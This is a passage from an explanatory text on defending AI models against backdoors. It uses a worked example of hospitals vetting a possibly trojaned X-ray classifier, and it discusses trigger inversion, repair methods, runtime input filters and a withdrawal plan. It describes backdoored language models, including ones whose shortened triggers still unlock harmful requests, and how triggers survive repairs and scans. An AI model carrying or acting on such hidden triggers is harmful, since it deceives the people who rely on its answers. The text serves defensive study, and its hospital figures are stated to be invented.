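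These results may not apply to an inherited trigger. In every experiment, the participants' own data contained the triggers, so the generators had examples to learn from. The hospitals' X-rays do not contain the laboratory's mark, but the method would still flag the smaller group in each class. At a hospital that treats mostly adults, that group might consist of children. The server would then train the model to be unsure about X-rays of children without removing the trigger.

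A flat answer, with equal probabilities for every class, is also less useful with two classes than with ten. If the repaired model gives a marked X-ray a 50% chance of being urgent, it no longer gives the attacker's chosen answer, but it still fails to detect the collapsed lung. The hospitals would need a rule that sends uncertain cases straight to a radiologist.

### Why nobody can certify that a trigger is gone

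Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved scientific problem. The methods tested in TrojAI can reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be certain the repaired model is clean.

The programme's results for language models were especially weak. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the repair with the best fidelity left an average attack success rate of 66%. Another entry lowered it to 41%, but the repaired models then scored 25% on a general knowledge test with four options per question, no better than guessing.

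The best fidelity was 0.52, which overstates how well the method worked. A repair that changes nothing gets a perfect score on every clean model, because it preserves all of that model's accuracy. The leaderboard averages imply that about 43% of the models were clean, so doing nothing would have scored about 0.43.

Many repair studies measure success only with the trigger that the researchers planted. This overstates how safe the model is, because a repair could block that trigger and miss a variant that works just as well. Li and colleagues tested shortened triggers on backdoored models that they had not yet repaired. In one Llama-2 model, the full phrase worked on 33 of 50 harmful requests, and the phrase without its first six letters worked on 35. In another model, the full trigger worked on 25 requests and its last three letters worked on only 3.

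The model may contain a second trigger that nobody has found. The hospitals would also be testing a pattern recovered by trigger inversion rather than the laboratory's actual mark. If that pattern activates the backdoor by a different route, a repair could block the pattern while the mark still works. The hospitals should therefore test moved, faded and partly covered versions of the pattern, and run a new search on the repaired model.

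### Checking inputs while the model is in use

Some defences leave the model's weights unchanged and examine each input. BadActs looks for unusual activations inside the model. Cui and colleagues tested it on a language model containing their P-Trojan backdoor, which survives fine-tuning. BadActs flagged 99% of the inputs with the trigger, but also 10% of clean inputs.

For a service that receives 100,000 clean inputs a day, that means:

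$$
100{,}000 \times 0.10 = 10{,}000 \text{ false alarms a day}
$$

If ten more inputs contained the trigger, the filter would catch about ten, so only one alarm in roughly 1,000 would be real. People who see that many false alarms will probably stop checking carefully.

The same filter could be practical on a smaller scale. If the ten hospitals took 2,000 X-rays a day, the filter would produce about 200 false alarms. A radiologist would need just under seven hours to check them at two minutes each. The hospitals would first have to find out whether the method works as well on X-rays as on text.

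A TrojAI team developed a filter for images that compares an input's activations with those of 300 reference images. One version rejects suspicious inputs, and another corrects the activations so that the model can still answer. These are the results on traffic signs:

| Version | Attack success | Accuracy of backdoored models | Accuracy of clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% |
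| Corrects activations | 7% | 96% | 98% |

The team trained the filter on 288 models, half of them backdoored, so it has the same practical drawback as weight analysis. Its performance also depends on the reference images. In a related test, attack success was 18% with suitable images, 26% when five of the 300 contained triggers, and 29% when the images came from a different source.

Another approach is to clean every input before it reaches the model. One TrojAI team blurred images slightly, because many triggers are sharp, fine details. On an X-ray, blurring could also hide the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung. The hospitals could more safely crop or cover the borders, where machines print letters and codes, but this would not remove a mark over the lungs. For language models, Lethe adds dictionary definitions of important words to the user's prompt, which is meant to draw the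 model's attention away from a trigger.

Reese and colleagues suggest picking out suspicious inputs with a filter that takes little compute, then examining them with a slower, more accurate method. The hospitals could also use confirmed cases to improve a later repair.

### Limiting what the model may do

A wrong answer causes less harm if the model has little power to act on it. The laboratory's backdoor is dangerous because a "routine" label could delay treatment. If the hospitals let the model move an X-ray forward in the queue but never back, a marked X-ray of a collapsed lung would wait as long as it would have without the model. The patient would lose the benefit of faster treatment, but the attacker could not add a delay.

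This rule protects patients only if radiologists read every X-ray with the same care. They might look less closely at one labelled "routine", so the software should not show them that label. The queue would also need a maximum waiting time, because X-rays that the model moves forward delay the others.

A language model that drafts radiology reports should not be able to run commands, send messages or open other patients' records. These limits would stop a backdoor from leaking data through a tool, but they would not stop it from leaving a finding out of the draft, so a radiologist should compare each draft with the image before signing it.

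### The hospitals reach a decision

The figures in this part of the hospital case are invented. The hospitals have confirmed that their file matches the laboratory's hash, but they cannot inspect the laboratory's training data. Trigger inversion finds a small corner pattern that changes the model's answer from "urgent" to "routine" for 62% of the urgent X-rays that the model otherwise classifies correctly. In three classifiers the hospitals trust, the most effective pattern of that size does this for only 4%.

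Before going further, they agree not to release a model if any small pattern changes more than 10% of these answers. They also start joint training of a fallback model, using a different public network from the one the laboratory used for its own model. Otherwise, a backdoor in the laboratory's starting network would affect both models.

They keep an untouched copy of the laboratory's model and work on another. They prune it, use a forgetting-and-relearning repair, and fine-tune all the weights on clean X-rays. They put six more copies, each with a harmless planted trigger, through the same steps. Then they scan the repaired model, train it jointly and scan it again:

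| Test | As delivered | After repair and fine-tuning | After joint training | Fallback after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered pattern | 62% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Same pattern, moved or faded | 55% | 7% | 5% | 2% |
| Most effective pattern in a new search | 62% | 8% | 31% | 5% |
| Planted triggers still above 10% | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | Not tested |
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 93% | 96% | 94% |

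The scan after fine-tuning finds nothing above the limit, but one planted trigger has survived. Since the repair did not remove a trigger that the hospitals know about, it may also have left unknown ones in place. The hospitals continue only because joint training may weaken any remaining triggers and no patient depends on the model yet.

After joint training, the recovered pattern has almost no effect, but a new search finds a different pattern that changes 31% of the answers. Joint training may have activated a dormant backdoor or taught the model a harmful shortcut, or the earlier scan may have missed a second trigger. The hospitals can apply their limit without knowing which explanation is right. If they had tested only the recovered pattern, they would have recorded a 1% success rate and released the model.

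They reject the laboratory's model and release the fallback, which is two percentage points less accurate and so makes about 20 more errors in every 1,000 X-rays. If the last scan had found nothing above the limit, they could reasonably have accepted the laboratory's model, but only with restrictions on its use. The fallback gets the same restrictions, because its clean scans do not prove that it has no backdoor. It can move X-rays forward but not back, and a radiologist reads every image.

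Before the release, all ten hospitals sign a plan for withdrawing the model:

- Any hospital may stop using the model at once, without asking the others.
- It alerts the other nine through a channel that does not depend on the coordinating server, since an intruder may control that server.
- Every hospital switches off the model with the stated hash on the same day and returns to reading X-rays in the order in which they arrive.
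- Each one confirms that it has also withdrawn any adapters or student models derived from it.
- Each one uses its logs, which record the model's hash with every answer, to find the patients whose X-rays the model handled.

The hospitals practise the procedure once before the model goes into use. They also keep the weights inside the consortium, because they could not withdraw copies that outsiders had downloaded.
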